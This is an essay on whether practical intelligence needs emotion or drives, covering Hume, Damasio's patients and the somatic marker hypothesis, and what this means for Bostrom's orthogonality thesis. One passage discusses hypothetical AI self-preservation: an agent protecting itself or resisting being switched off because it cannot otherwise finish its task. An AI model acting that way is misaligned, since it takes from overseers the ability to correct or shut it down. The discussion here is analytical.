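# Whether practical intelligence requires emotion or drives, and what that means for the goals of AI

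## The claim that intelligence needs emotion or drives

Practical intelligence is the ability to choose and carry out actions that achieve ends. A person can be strong in this ability but poor at answering questions or solving set puzzles, or the reverse. Philosophers have long asked whether anything could have practical intelligence without emotions, or without drives such as hunger and curiosity. Neuroscientists have also asked this since the 1990s, and the question now bears on what goals an artificial intelligence could have.

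Many philosophers have wanted to keep emotion out of reasoning. The neurologist Antonio Damasio finds this idea in Plato and Kant, and most powerfully in Descartes. In the eighteenth century, David Hume argued instead that reason alone moves no one to act. Damasio revived the dispute with reports of patients whose brain damage ruined their judgement while sparing their intellect. In *Descartes' Error and the Future of Human Life* (1994), a short essay for Scientific American, he accepted that too much emotion can make people irrational, but concluded from these patients that having none is an even greater problem.

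Some readers applied this directly to machines. In *The extraordinary work of the neurobiologist Antonio Damasio* (1996), a journalist concluded that computers will never think like human beings. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had already said that the real question was whether machines could be intelligent without any emotions, a remark repeated in *Representing and Using Knowledge with the Contextual Evaluation Model* (2019).

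In his latest book, reviewed in Eagleman's *I feel, therefore I am* (2026), Damasio argues that a mind emerges only when a living body gives its internal processes urgency, value and stakes. In the Nautilus interview *Does Consciousness Require a Body?* (2026), he traced consciousness to feelings related to the body. These recent statements are mostly about which things are conscious. His older claim about decisions is the one that bears on the separate question of whether an unconscious machine could still make good decisions.

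### Six terms and one dinner

A hungry mother gets home at six with two children to feed by seven. She shows practical intelligence when she finds no eggs, gives up on the omelette, sends the older child out for bread and starts a soup. Someone who could recite every recipe in the cookbook but had not started cooking by eight would have knowledge without practical intelligence.

*Valuation* is any process that ranks outcomes or options as better or worse, whether or not it involves feeling. The mother ranks soup above frozen pizza, and both above a takeaway. This counts as valuation whether the thought of soup appeals to her or she adds up the cost and time. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, similarly defines values as "systematic preferences", the criteria for preferring one option to another.

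*Affect* covers emotions, moods and feelings, including how pleasant or unpleasant they are. Examples are her irritation about the eggs and her pleasure at the smell of frying onions. Affect is easy to confuse with valuation, but *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026) gives good reasons to keep them apart. The belief that ten thousand deaths are worse than a thousand is a different kind of state from a feeling. A person can also want something badly, get it, and feel little or no pleasure, as plausibly happens in some addictions.

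A *drive* is a standing source of motivation that starts behaviour and keeps it going. Hunger sent the mother to the kitchen and keeps her there. Hunger also feels unpleasant, and Williams lists it among the states that have affect, but the drive is the push towards food rather than the unpleasant feeling. Affect and drive usually occur together, but Williams cites research on mammals suggesting that liking a thing and wanting it depend on distinct brain networks and neurotransmitters.

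An agent pursues a *final goal* for its own sake and an *instrumental goal* because it helps to achieve something else. If a mother wants bread to feed her children, their wellbeing might be her final goal, and getting the bread is an instrumental one. If a neighbour brought over a casserole, she would stop thinking about the bread but care about the children as much as before.

### The orthogonality thesis

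In AI, the main target of the argument about emotion is the orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) formulates in *The Superintelligent Will*. The thesis is that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so an agent with more or less any level of intelligence could, in principle, have more or less any final goal. ("Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the two axes of a graph.) In Bostrom's deliberately odd examples, a very intelligent machine's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculate the decimals of pi, or make paperclips.

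Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning", which is close to practical intelligence as defined above and leaves open whether the agent is wise or good. The thesis concerns what is possible, and does not imply that engineers would find it easy to give a machine a goal of their choosing. Bostrom also allows some weak exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory for complicated motives, and a mind with an urgent wish to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

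Emotion is relevant because people's goals seem to depend on the kind of creature they are. Bostrom accepts this for anything that evolved, and says that even an alien would probably have motives related to food, injury or offspring. But he argues that an artificial mind need not care about any of these for their own sake.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) that human intelligence is a strongly integrated system whose parts include emotions, desires, a sense of selfhood and common sense, and that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea of a separable "pure rationality". If the parts cannot be separated, a designer could not keep the intelligence and replace the rest with a goal such as making paperclips. However, Mitchell writes only that it is "not at all clear" that the parts can be separated, which is not evidence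 that they cannot. The research she draws on also concerns humans, and she was writing in mid-2021, before the public could test the idea on ChatGPT.

### The argument in steps

Put together from these works, the case against the orthogonality thesis runs like this:

1. People who lose emotion decide badly.
2. So human practical intelligence depends on emotion.
3. So any practical intelligence, human or not, needs a motivational system.
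4. So a capable AI could hold only some final goals.

Each "so" is a separate inference, and each needs support that the line before it does not supply.

**From 1 to 2.** The patients mostly have damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes, above the eye sockets. According to *The role of emotion in decision-making*, this damage interferes with the normal processing of emotional signals but spares most basic cognitive functions. Impaired emotion is therefore the obvious explanation for the patients' bad decisions, but the injury might also destroy some other function, such as the ability to notice that a once profitable option has stopped paying. The missing emotion would then be a second symptom that plays no part in the bad decisions. Damasio himself writes that patients lose their ability to decide rationally "along with" their ability to process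 emotion normally, which says only that the two losses occur together. To establish line 2, researchers have to find one loss without the other, or observe an emotional signal influencing a choice.

It is also unclear what "emotion" means in line 2. *Emotion, decision making and the orbitofrontal cortex* (2000) describes Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis, which holds that signals that arise as the body regulates itself influence decisions, sometimes unconsciously. So line 2 could be true, in Damasio's sense, of a person who felt nothing in particular while choosing.

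The inference from 2 to 3 generalises from one species to every possible agent, and it changes the subject from emotion to motivation. Some researchers make the generalisation openly. In *Emotional control* (2011), a paper on AI, the physicist Gros states a belief that emotional control belongs to the inner core of any universal intelligence. More recently, *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) concludes that general intelligence "appears to require emotion-like architecture" and that emotions may be a solution on which different intelligent systems converge. The paper makes this conclusion conditional on one reading of the evidence about internal representations that work like emotions. When those representations are in a language model, the evidence is weaker than it looks, because the model may have picked them up from the human writing it learned from. A system that had never been exposed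 to human language would be a much better test.

Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, reject the generalisation about emotion. They point out that an intelligent agent need not be a living organism just because all of them so far have been. They count affect as a property of human intelligence specifically, and think that an uncaring algorithm could be intelligent if it achieved its goals effectively. But they accept line 3, because they think an agent needs motivation to set its goals and measure progress towards them. Line 3 can therefore be true even if the patients were misdescribed, and it does not confirm line 2.

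**From 3 to 4.** A motivational system has to aim at something, but this doesn't rule out paperclips. Bostrom's imaginary paperclip-maker is strongly motivated to make them. Line 4 needs a further premise, that only motivational systems with certain goals can support intelligence.

Heylighen reaches a conclusion like line 4 by a different argument. He holds that living things have a drive in a strong sense, an inherent urge to maintain, repair and reproduce themselves, and that their values grew out of it. Language models, he says, have no such drive. He still denies that the orthogonality thesis applies to them, because they absorb human values and human knowledge together from the same texts. He and Mitchell therefore both oppose Bostrom, but they disagree about what a capable machine must have. Mitchell doubts that intelligence can be separated from desires and selfhood, while Heylighen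 considers language models remarkably intelligent even though they have no drives of their own.

### Three strengths of the conclusion

The claim that intelligence needs emotion can mean that it needs valuation, affect, or particular drives such as self-preservation. Damasio makes all three claims within a page of his essay. He says that emotion supplies the "weights" that his patients' reasoning lacks, which is a claim about valuation. He also says that the absence of emotion harms rationality, which is a claim about affect, and he suspects that reason originates in the machinery that keeps an organism alive, including its drives and instincts. A reader could accept the claim about valuation and reject the other two.

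The claim that intelligence needs valuation is the weakest of the claims and the easiest to defend. Its support is mainly conceptual and mathematical. Ma and Narayanan argue that a system which only predicts does not rank the things it predicts, so nothing in it marks one state of the world as worth moving towards. The claim risks becoming true by definition, because Ma and Narayanan list motivation among the four properties that make up intelligence, and Bostrom's definition includes means-ends reasoning, which already presupposes an end. Evidence from patients and animals can help if it shows what happens when knowledge survives but the ranking, or the push to act on it, is lost. The claim is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, since a paperclip-maker also ranks outcomes, by the number of paperclips in them.

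People who can still rank options but no longer have feelings about them would be a telling test of whether human decisions depend on affect. If they reliably fail in daily life, affect contributes something to human decisions that valuation alone does not. The claim that all possible agents need affect is harder to establish but easier to refute, because a single agent that pursued its ends well for a long time without affect would refute it. The difficulty is knowing that the agent lacks affect. Williams defines *functional* affect as a state with the causal role of pleasant or unpleasant feelings, whether or not anyone consciously experiences it. Pleasant states typically motivate more of whatever is going on, and unpleasant states motivate less. An experimenter can therefore look for this role without first settling whether a machine is conscious, but has to show that the state does more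 than encode a preference or a judgement of value.

*Emotions as abstract evaluation criteria in biological and artificial intelligences* (2021) uses "emotion" less strictly. It argues that pure logic cannot tell an agent how to divide its time among the things it might do, and that synthetic emotions would be functionally equivalent to human ones but not necessarily felt. An agent does need something to rank the possible uses of its time. But if whatever does the ranking counts as an emotion, then the claim that intelligence needs affect becomes only the claim that it needs valuation.

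The claim about particular drives is the strongest of the three, and the only one that would directly narrow the range of final goals. To establish it, someone would have to show that losing one drive alone destroys practical intelligence in general, or that every workable design needs that drive. The brain's evolutionary history is not enough to show this. Reason may well have grown out of the drive to survive, as Damasio suspects, but it may no longer need that drive. Ma and Narayanan treat survival as one difficult, long-lasting goal in a changing environment, and think another sufficiently complex goal could take its place.

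Behaviour can also mislead on this point. Bostrom expects that an agent that did not care about its own survival would often protect itself anyway, because it could not finish its task if it ceased to exist. Stephen Omohundro, who wrote early papers on the subject, called such tendencies "basic drives". Bostrom dislikes the word because it suggests a felt urge, and remarks that nobody would say people have a drive to fill out their tax return. An AI that resisted being switched off would therefore be weak evidence of a survival drive. A better test is whether it would still resist when staying on no longer helped it achieve any other goal.

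This section starts with the human case because that makes the evidence easiest to follow. Hume's argument comes first, since it bears on whether thought could move anyone to act without a desire. Damasio's patients, the gambling experiments his group built to test them, and studies of people with reduced feedback from the body all concern the inference from line 1 to line 2. People and animals that have lost motivation itself show what drive contributes when knowledge and skill remain. The section then covers computational theories of what emotion does in a decision and whether anything else could do it, followed by experiments on language models that test this outside biology. It ends with whether a need for motivation limits final goals, because judging that depends on the earlier evidence.

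## Hume's argument that reason alone moves no one

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume set out to prove that reason alone can never move anyone to act, and that it can never oppose a passion in directing the will. He was rejecting a view philosophers commonly held at the time, that reason and passion are rivals and a good person lets reason win. Mattey, in a commentary on the section, traces this view back at least to Plato's *Republic* and names the Stoics as its most prominent defenders.

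If Hume was right, a mind that cared about nothing would do nothing, even with complete knowledge and faultless logic. This conclusion is very close to line 3 of the earlier argument, that any practical intelligence needs a motivational system, and Hume reached it without any evidence about brains.

Hume used the word "passion" broadly. *Of liberty and necessity*, slightly earlier in the same book, lists desire and aversion as passions alongside grief, joy, hope and fear. Wanting to catch a train is therefore a passion in his sense.

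### Why knowledge leaves the will alone

Hume begins by dividing reasoning into two kinds. People reason about relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, or they reason from experience about how things in the world are connected, especially as causes and effects.

Arithmetic by itself does not move anyone to act. Hume's example is a merchant who totals his account with someone because he wants to know what payment will settle a debt. The answer matters to him only because of what the payment will bring about. Pure calculation therefore affects action only by improving people's beliefs about causes and effects.

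Hume then argues that beliefs about causes and effects cannot motivate anyone on their own either. People are attracted to whatever they expect to bring pleasure and averse to whatever they expect to bring pain, and these feelings extend to what they believe are the causes and effects of those things. Reasoning identifies the causes and effects. If the mother making dinner learns that the corner shop has bread, she acts on the news because she wants her children fed. A passer-by who hears the same news but wants neither bread nor anything bread could get him does not act on it.

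Because reason alone cannot produce an action, Hume argues, it cannot oppose a passion either. Only an opposing impulse can hold a passion back, and anything able to supply that impulse could also produce an action by itself if no passion stood in its way. On Hume's view, a dieter who puts back the cake is moved by a different desire, perhaps the desire to be healthy, even if she thinks her reason overcame her appetite. Hume concludes that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

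The argument is weakest in its opening division. If people can also reason about what is worth wanting, Hume has left out the one kind of reasoning that his opponents think moves people. He argues separately that people cannot reason this way. A belief represents the world and can therefore be false, but a passion, he claims, represents nothing. Being angry no more refers to another object than being thirsty or more than five feet tall does. Reason works by exposing falsehood, so it cannot show that a passion is mistaken.

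Hume's claim that passions are not about anything is hard to accept, since people are usually angry at someone about something. But he could have made the weaker claim that passions cannot be true or false. A wish for rain is about rain, but it cannot be false, because wishing for rain is different from thinking that it is raining.

### The scratched finger

Hume allows that a passion can be called unreasonable in two cases. Someone may fear or hope for a thing that does not exist, or may choose means that will not achieve her end. In both cases the mistake is in a belief, and the passion ends once the person corrects the belief. For example, Hume might long for a fruit because he expects it to taste excellent, but the longing stops once someone convinces him that it doesn't.

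Hume holds that a preference can be contrary to reason only if it involves a false belief. He writes that it is "not contrary to reason" for him to prefer the end of the world to a scratch on his finger. He says the same of choosing his own ruin to spare a stranger slight discomfort, and of knowingly preferring a smaller good for himself to a larger one. The example of the stranger shows that he is not defending selfishness. Hume could still call a man who would sacrifice the world for his finger cruel or mad, but could not accuse him of a mistake in reasoning. Such a man might predict and plan as well as anyone.

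### Passions that feel like nothing much

Hume thought a desire could move someone to act without a surge of feeling. He describes calm desires that "produce little emotion in the mind", such as benevolence, love of life, kindness to children, and a general appetite for good and aversion to evil. He also lists resentment, though it can be violent too. A parent who saves every month for a child's education may feel nothing in particular on the day the payment goes out.

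People mistake these calm desires for reason, Hume says, because reasoning is quiet too. When calm passions prevail over violent ones, people call it strength of mind. So his claim that action needs passion is much weaker than the claim that it needs affect. Affect still has some role, since he thinks many desires begin with the prospect of pleasure or pain. But his argument about causes and effects requires only that the agent prefer one outcome to another, wherever that preference came from.

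The calm passions also create a difficulty for Hume. If a desire can operate without being felt, nobody can tell by introspection whether a quiet decision came from a calm desire or from reason. He attributes such decisions to desire mainly because he thinks he has already proved that reason cannot move anyone, so he can't use them as independent evidence for that claim.

### Direction of fit

Hume remarks that people know calm desires more by their effects than by how they feel. Modern Humeans have built a theory on this idea. The philosopher Michael Smith gives the best-known version in *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987), which treats a desire as a set of dispositions to act in certain ways given certain beliefs. Smith separates desires from beliefs by their *direction of fit*. A belief ought to fit the world, whereas the world has to change to fit a desire.

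Smith explains the metaphor by what happens when a person perceives that something is not so. Suppose the mother believes there is bread in the house and then finds the bread bin empty. Her belief tends to disappear, but her desire that there be bread in the house tends to remain, and it disposes her to send a child to the shop.

He then argues, in support of Hume, that a desire is part of whatever moves anyone to act. His reasoning is that having a reason that actually moves you involves having a goal. Having a goal means being in a state that the world must fit, and only desires are states of that kind.

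An opponent could ask why a single state can't be both a belief and a motive. Someone's belief that she ought to visit her sick aunt might be open to correction by the facts, as beliefs are, and also move her to go. Smith considers such a state incoherent, because seeing that its content is false would have to make it both fade and persist. His argument works if the state has a single content. But "I ought to visit my aunt" and "I visit my aunt" are different contents, and noticing that she hasn't visited doesn't refute the belief that she ought to. Pettit, in *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), replied within the year that Smith had neither identified the central issue between the two sides nor settled it.

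The theory also risks becoming trivial. Smith widens "desire" to "pro-attitude", a term for any state of being in favour of something, so that it covers hopes and wishes. MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes on his article point out that if whatever gets a person to act counts as a desire, then every action has a desire behind it by definition. In ordinary speech, "want" has a narrower meaning. *How verbal reports of desire may mislead* notes that many people say they don't want to get out of bed or do the housework, but do both.

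Sinhababu (2009), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, tries to give the theory more content. He counts aversions as desires, so the reluctant cleaner may be acting on a dislike of living in a mess. He also describes features of desire other than causing action. Desires make good news about their object pleasant and bad news unpleasant. They direct attention, so a hungry person who walks into a kitchen notices the coconut cream pie rather than the grain of the table. Vivid images also strengthen desires. Sinhababu borrows an example from Hume. The Athenians vote down a secret plan after hearing only that it would be very advantageous and very unjust. He suggests that if they had known the plan was to burn the other Greeks' ships, they could have pictured naval supremacy and might have voted for it.

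These claims could turn out to be false, which is an advantage. But Sinhababu defends them only for humans, and he does not think the Humean theory is necessarily true of all agents. This makes it hard for a Humean to draw conclusions about feeling in machines from either Smith's account or Sinhababu's. Almost any agent could have the dispositions Smith describes, but having them implies nothing about feeling. Sinhababu does include pleasure and displeasure in his account of desire, but his evidence comes only from humans.

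### Nagel's shopper

The American philosopher Thomas Nagel accepts that a desire accompanies every intentional action, but in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970) he denies that the desire must help motivate the action. His argument takes barely two paragraphs, and Pigden, in *A Niggle at Nagel*, complains that it has bewitched eminent philosophers including Philippa Foot, John McDowell and Jonathan Dancy.

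Nagel distinguishes *unmotivated* desires, from which deliberation starts, from *motivated* desires, which people reach by deliberating. Foot gives the example of a man who goes shopping today because otherwise he will be hungry tomorrow. He may not be hungry now. He does want to avoid being hungry tomorrow, but on Nagel's account, saying so only repeats that the thought of tomorrow's hunger moves him. That thought alone may have moved him to shop. If so, another person's pain might also move someone who had no earlier desire to help, and reason could require altruism.

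Pigden replies that Nagel has refuted only a poor argument for Hume's view, one that infers a desire from the mere fact that somebody acted. The description "he shopped so as not to go hungry" may logically imply a desire, but it doesn't follow that the desire played no part in causing the action. Similarly, "she died of poisoning" logically implies that there was poison, but the poison still caused her death.

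Humeans can also explain the shopper. On their account, he has a calm, long-standing desire for his own future comfort, and his belief about the empty fridge shows him how to satisfy it. Sinhababu generalises this into the principle that reasoning can change a desire only if another desire was among its starting points. To refute the principle, Nagel would need a case in which a belief produced a desire with no older desire behind it. Because calm desires are hard to notice, such a case would be hard to recognise, and a Humean would struggle to prove that the older desire was there.

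The two sides disagree more clearly about whether someone could hold the belief and remain unmoved. Pigden imagines a rational mantis from Mars with a taste for human brains. She knows that eating his brain would be wrong, but this knowledge doesn't motivate her to refrain. Humeans find nothing puzzling in her. Nagel's followers can call her irrational because a rational being responds to such facts, but Pigden objects that this wins the argument by definition. His objection is fair, but it doesn't show that the mantis is possible.

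Hurley, in *Desire, Judgment, and Reason*, explores a middle position, on which desire is involved in all motivation but reason can assess the desires themselves. Piper, in the chapter *Nagel's Internalism*, thinks Nagel may already have conceded too much in this direction by allowing that certain general desires embody our acceptance of the principles of practical reason. If agents do need desires, the remaining dispute is about where desires come from and whether reason can correct them.

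### Korsgaard on failing to take the means

Christine Korsgaard, a leading defender of Kant's ethics, returns to the gap in Hume's opening division in *Skepticism about practical reason* (1986). She distinguishes *content scepticism*, the doubt that reason can determine what anyone should pursue, from *motivational scepticism*, the doubt that reason could move anyone to pursue it. She argues that motivational scepticism always depends on content scepticism. If reason did determine that people should pursue certain ends, the fact that some people ignore those ends would not show that reason is powerless, because people are not always rational.

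In *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism*, Russell sets out Korsgaard's main example and then answers it. Hume assumes that anyone who wants an end, and sees an easy way to achieve it, will feel some motivation to take it. Korsgaard thinks people can lack that motivation. In her example, a man with toothache wants it to stop, knows that a dentist would stop it and has an appointment in an hour, but he stays at home. Hume would have to say that the man doesn't really want relief, or wants something else more. Korsgaard says that he may simply be irrational, perhaps because grief, rage or illness has broken the connection between his reasoning and his will. She can also imagine a being that works out the means to its ends perfectly and is never moved by the result.

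If Korsgaard is right, a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it are not always enough to make someone act. The agent must also be disposed to act on the two together, a disposition she calls rationality. It is not another belief about causes, and it doesn't seem to be another desire either. If rationality can motivate people to take the means to an end they already want, she sees no reason to rule out in advance that it could motivate them in other ways.

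Russell answers that Korsgaard has explained why reasons sometimes fail to motivate people, but not how they succeed. If a flame fails to light something, dampness may explain the failure, but we can still ask how flames make dry things burn. Humeans say that the motivation comes from a desire the agent already has, whereas Korsgaard says only that a rational agent will respond to reasons. *A Defence of a Humean View of Motivation* similarly asks how a belief, which is supposed to fit the world, could produce a desire by itself. Hubin (1999), in *What's special about humeanism*, adds that Humean theories connect reasons with motivation in a distinctive way. If people's reasons depend on their desires, it is easy to see how those reasons can move them.

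Russell is right that Korsgaard needs to give an explanation, but the Humeans' own explanation explains less than it seems to. If a desire is just a disposition to act, as Smith holds, then saying that a desire moved someone means little more than that she was disposed to do what she did. Korsgaard can appeal to a disposition too. In reply to Bernard Williams, who held that reasons must draw on motives the agent already has, she suggests that every rational being's motives include a capacity to respond to pure practical reason. A Humean who uses "desire" loosely enough could call that capacity a desire, but they would still disagree about whether reason determines what the capacity aims at.

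### What an agent needs, and what it may want

If Hume is right, an agent needs some state that favours certain outcomes and disposes the agent to bring them about. In the terms used earlier, this is valuation connected to action. The argument doesn't require the state to feel like anything, or to resemble hunger or a wish to survive. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, treats innate drives as very primitive desires, and on that basis counts kangaroos, magpies, great white sharks and perhaps some insects as agents. A drive is one kind of desire in this sense, and the theory allows others.

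Hume's argument also leaves open what an agent's final goals could be. If a machine tries to make paperclips out of sand, reason can correct its false belief about sand but not its wish for paperclips. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis fits Hume's view well, though it may not depend on his argument.

Smith accepts Hume's account of motivation but thinks we can still reason a good deal about which ends to have. In *The Moral Problem* (1994) he argued that ideal reasoners would all converge on the same basic desires. He now thinks that argument failed. To explain why, he imagines two philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who consider each other's arguments carefully, yet one ends up a utilitarian and the other a contractualist. Smith can't say which of them reasoned badly without assuming in advance which desires are correct. He has since tried to show that the nature of agency gives every agent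 capable of reflection certain moral obligations. Even if this works, a paperclip-maker that ignored those obligations would be a bad agent by Smith's standard, but that wouldn't make it impossible or incompetent.

If Nagel is right, line 3 loses much of its force, because a belief could move an agent that had no prior desire for the end in question. Yet something like line 4 might still hold. A sufficiently rational machine that understood what its plans would do to people might acquire a desire not to harm them, and its designers could not count on its desire for paperclips to prevail. This limit on its final goals would come from reason, not emotion, so it would not support the claim that intelligence needs feelings.

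Korsgaard's 1986 argument yields a weaker, conditional conclusion: *if* reason recommends certain ends, it can move rational agents towards them. In *How We Can Be Free*, Korsgaard (2024) defends the stronger view that Kant's moral law, like the principle of taking the means to one's ends, is part of what it is to act, so every agent is answerable to morality. But she also thinks that agents can fail to respond to principles that bind them, as the man with toothache does. A machine could be highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense and still be as unmoved by the moral law as Pigden's mantis. Such a machine would keep making paperclips, even though Korsgaard would call it irrational.

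Her view would limit the goals of capable machines only if being good at planning required responsiveness to moral reasons. Whether it does is partly an empirical question, at least for humans, and some philosophers have looked to Damasio's patients for an answer, since these patients can often say what ought to be done but then fail to do it.

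## Patients who kept their intellect and lost their judgement

The best known of these patients is Phineas Gage, a railway foreman in Vermont. In 1848 he was using an iron rod to pack sand over blasting powder when the powder exploded and drove the rod up through his skull. He survived with his memory intact. But his doctor, John Harlow, wrote that Gage's employers, who had thought him their most capable foreman, would not take him back because he had changed so much. Harlow described him as fitful, profane, impatient with advice, and always making plans that he soon abandoned.

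Harlow published that description in 1868, twenty years after the accident. Loring and Meador (2006), in *Case studies of focal prefrontal lesions in Man*, trace how doctors interpreted the case in the intervening years. In his first report, Harlow only hinted at a change, calling Gage childish and mentioning that he would not take $1,000 for a few pebbles. Henry Bigelow of Harvard then examined Gage and judged him "quite recovered in faculties of body and mind". Of the 14 mentions of Gage in American medical journals before 1868, 11 relied on Bigelow and none described any change in behaviour.

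The psychologist Malcolm Macmillan, who wrote a history of the case, has criticised Damasio and others for claiming more than this thin record supports. Retellings do tend to add details. Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence (2006), in *The somatic marker hypothesis*, write that Gage made risky financial decisions and that his family relations broke down, but neither detail appears in the passages of Harlow that Loring and Meador quote. Damasio, in *Descartes' Error* (1994), thinks Gage probably had an emotional defect, but admits that the record leaves this uncertain. Gage swore and lost patience, so it is not obvious that he had lost his emotions.

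### Elliot

The modern argument therefore depends mainly on a patient whom doctors could test. Paul Eslinger and Damasio described him in 1985 under the initials EVR, and Damasio later called him Elliot. *Impaired social response reversal* (2000) calls his case probably the best documented of its kind.

Elliot was a successful accountant in his thirties, with a wife and children, when he began to have headaches and neglect his work. Doctors found a tumour the size of a small orange pressing on both frontal lobes from below. Surgeons removed it, along with the frontal tissue it had damaged. Later scans showed damage to the underside and inner surface of both lobes, with much more on the right. The areas that control movement and language were undamaged.

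He went back to work after three months but needed prompting to get started in the morning. If he had a client's papers to sort, he might spend the whole day carefully reading one of them, or a whole afternoon deciding whether to sort them by date, size or relevance. Against his friends' advice, he put all his savings into a building business with a disreputable partner and lost everything. Several employers dismissed him for lateness and disorganisation. His wife left him, and a second marriage soon ended in divorce. He kept dead houseplants, six broken fans and three bags of empty orange juice cans. The authorities refused him disability benefits because he seemed intelligent and able-bodied, until Damasio explained that brain damage had caused his problems.

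Popular accounts often mention the hours Elliot spent on trivial choices. That detail is in the original report, which Linquist and Bartol quote at length in *Two Myths about Somatic Markers*. Elliot took about two hours to get ready for work. To choose a restaurant, he discussed each one's seating plan, menu, atmosphere and management, then drove round to see how busy they were, and still could not decide.

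Accounts differ on how Elliot left his job. Damasio writes that his employer dismissed him after he ignored repeated advice, while Loring and Meador, summarising the 1985 report, say he quit to join the building business. This affects the diagnosis a little, because being unable to stick to a task is a different problem from leaving a good job for a bad scheme.

### What the tests found

Two years after the operation, Elliot had a verbal IQ of 120 and a performance IQ of 108, where 100 is average. He scored 140 on a standard memory scale. He also did well on tests that people with frontal damage often fail, such as the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people sort cards by colour, shape or number and have to notice when the examiner changes the rule. Many patients with frontal damage stick to the old rule, but Elliot completed all six categories in 70 sorts. This is some evidence that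 he could notice when an approach had stopped working, though he had nothing to win or lose in the test.

Earlier examiners had found no sign of brain disease and concluded that Elliot's problems were emotional and psychological. They recommended psychotherapy, which failed.

He might have forgotten how people behave and what they expect of each other. Jeffrey Saver, a colleague of Damasio's, tested this with five tasks, which he and Damasio published in 1991:

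- **Thinking of options.** Elliot had to suggest ways out of social difficulties, such as how to stop a spouse getting angry about a broken flower pot. He had plenty of ideas. When the problem was a friend who wanted to watch a different television programme, he suggested changing the channel, taking turns, using another set and, as a last resort, getting rid of the television.
- **Foreseeing consequences.** In one story, a bank teller hands over too much money. Elliot mentioned more possible consequences than the comparison group did.
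- **Planning.** He had to explain how a person could get from one situation to another, for example from being new in a neighbourhood to having many good friends there. Damasio calls his performance impeccable.
- **Predicting events.** He looked at 30 cartoons of people together and chose what would probably happen next. His score was normal.
- **Moral reasoning.** He had to say whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife, and why. On a five-stage scale of moral development, he scored between 4 and 5. According to the studies Damasio cites, only 11 per cent of middle-class American men have reached stage 5 by the age of 36.

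At the end of one session, after listing many workable options, Elliot smiled and added, "And after all this, I still wouldn't know what to do!"

Damasio took this remark as a clue that Elliot had the knowledge and could reason with it, but that something failed when he had to choose. By Damasio's account, though, only the moral interview required a choice between courses of action. Linquist and Bartol point out that the reports conflict on how Elliot handled such questions. The 1985 paper says he always answered without hesitation, whereas the 1991 paper says he was reluctant to choose and needed prompting. Neither study measured how long he took. So the laboratory evidence that he had trouble choosing is mostly the impression reported in 1991, which contradicts the one reported in 1985.

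### Knowing but not feeling

Damasio admits that he at first overlooked Elliot's emotions because Elliot seemed merely reserved. But Elliot described the ruin of his life so calmly that Damasio felt he was suffering more than Elliot. In many hours of conversation, Damasio saw no sadness, impatience or frustration. Elliot was rarely angry, and never for long.

Damasio's colleague Daniel Tranel showed Elliot pictures of burning houses, collapsing buildings and people about to drown. Elliot then told Damasio that subjects that used to stir strong emotions in him no longer caused any reaction, good or bad. His report is better evidence than Damasio's impressions, because many healthy people are reserved and only Elliot could compare his feelings with those he had before the illness.

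A 1990 study suggests that such patients had not lost all emotional response. Damasio's group measured skin conductance, which rises with slight sweating, while patients with vmPFC damage looked at pictures of nudes and car crashes. Linquist and Bartol report that the patients lacked the rise seen in healthy people when they looked in silence, but responded normally when they described the pictures aloud.

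So the patients' bodies could still react to emotional material, at least once the patients had put it into words. This fits a suggestion Eslinger and Damasio made in 1985. A laboratory question presents the relevant facts together, already in words. In daily life the same facts arrive at different times and through different senses, and they may not have triggered the knowledge Elliot needed.

### How a somatic marker is meant to work

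The somatic marker hypothesis is Damasio's account of what these patients had lost. Consider an accountant who is thinking of going into business with someone of doubtful reputation. Combining the descriptions in Dunn and colleagues and in Linquist and Bartol, the theory runs as follows:

1. **Learning.** Years ago, a partner cheated the accountant, and his heart raced and his stomach tightened. His brain linked that bodily reaction to that kind of situation. The original reaction needed the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain that is involved in emotion, and the link needs the vmPFC.
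2. **Reactivation.** When he now imagines signing the contract, the vmPFC brings the reaction back. His stomach may really tighten, which Damasio calls the "body loop". Or his brain may simulate the change without waiting for his body to produce it, which is the "as-if loop".
3. **Filtering.** The signal marks the partnership as a bad option and he drops it, possibly without noticing any feeling. A good signal would have drawn him towards the option and helped keep it in his mind.
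4. **Reasoning.** He compares the costs and benefits of the remaining options.

Someone without markers would have to reason about every option. In a complicated situation he might never finish, or he might choose something most people would have dismissed immediately, and Elliot did both.

The as-if loop makes the theory hard to test, because a marker could be at work in someone whose body shows no change. Linquist and Bartol also say that whether a marker counts as an emotion is a separate question. An unfelt marker would be valuation without affect in the ordinary sense. In the theory, human valuation depends on the body, or on the brain's model of the body, but this doesn't rule out another kind of agent ranking its options by other means.

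### Which decisions, and which part of them

Colombetti (2008), in *The Somatic Marker Hypotheses*, argues that Damasio has never stated the theory clearly and that it is at least two theories. The general hypothesis is that bodily states embody people's preferences, and that nobody can make a decision without them. The specific hypothesis is that bodily states help by anticipating the long-term results of each option.

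The general hypothesis predicts that a person without preferences will be unable to choose, whereas the specific one predicts that a person who can't anticipate long-term results will choose easily but badly. Elliot fits the general hypothesis when choosing a restaurant and the specific one when investing his savings. Colombetti thinks neither has adequate evidence, and she does not see how an experiment could refute the general hypothesis as it stands. If every preference counts as a bodily state by definition, nobody can choose without bodily states.

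Linquist and Bartol divide a decision into five stages and ask at which of them the markers are meant to act. Someone going out to dinner has to notice that there is a decision to make, think of some restaurants, consider what is good or bad about each, rank them, and go to one. Damasio and his colleagues have suggested a role for markers at every stage. They have also been inconsistent about whether markers are necessary or merely helpful, and about whether they make decisions faster or better. Linquist and Bartol count at least 38 different hypotheses as a result.

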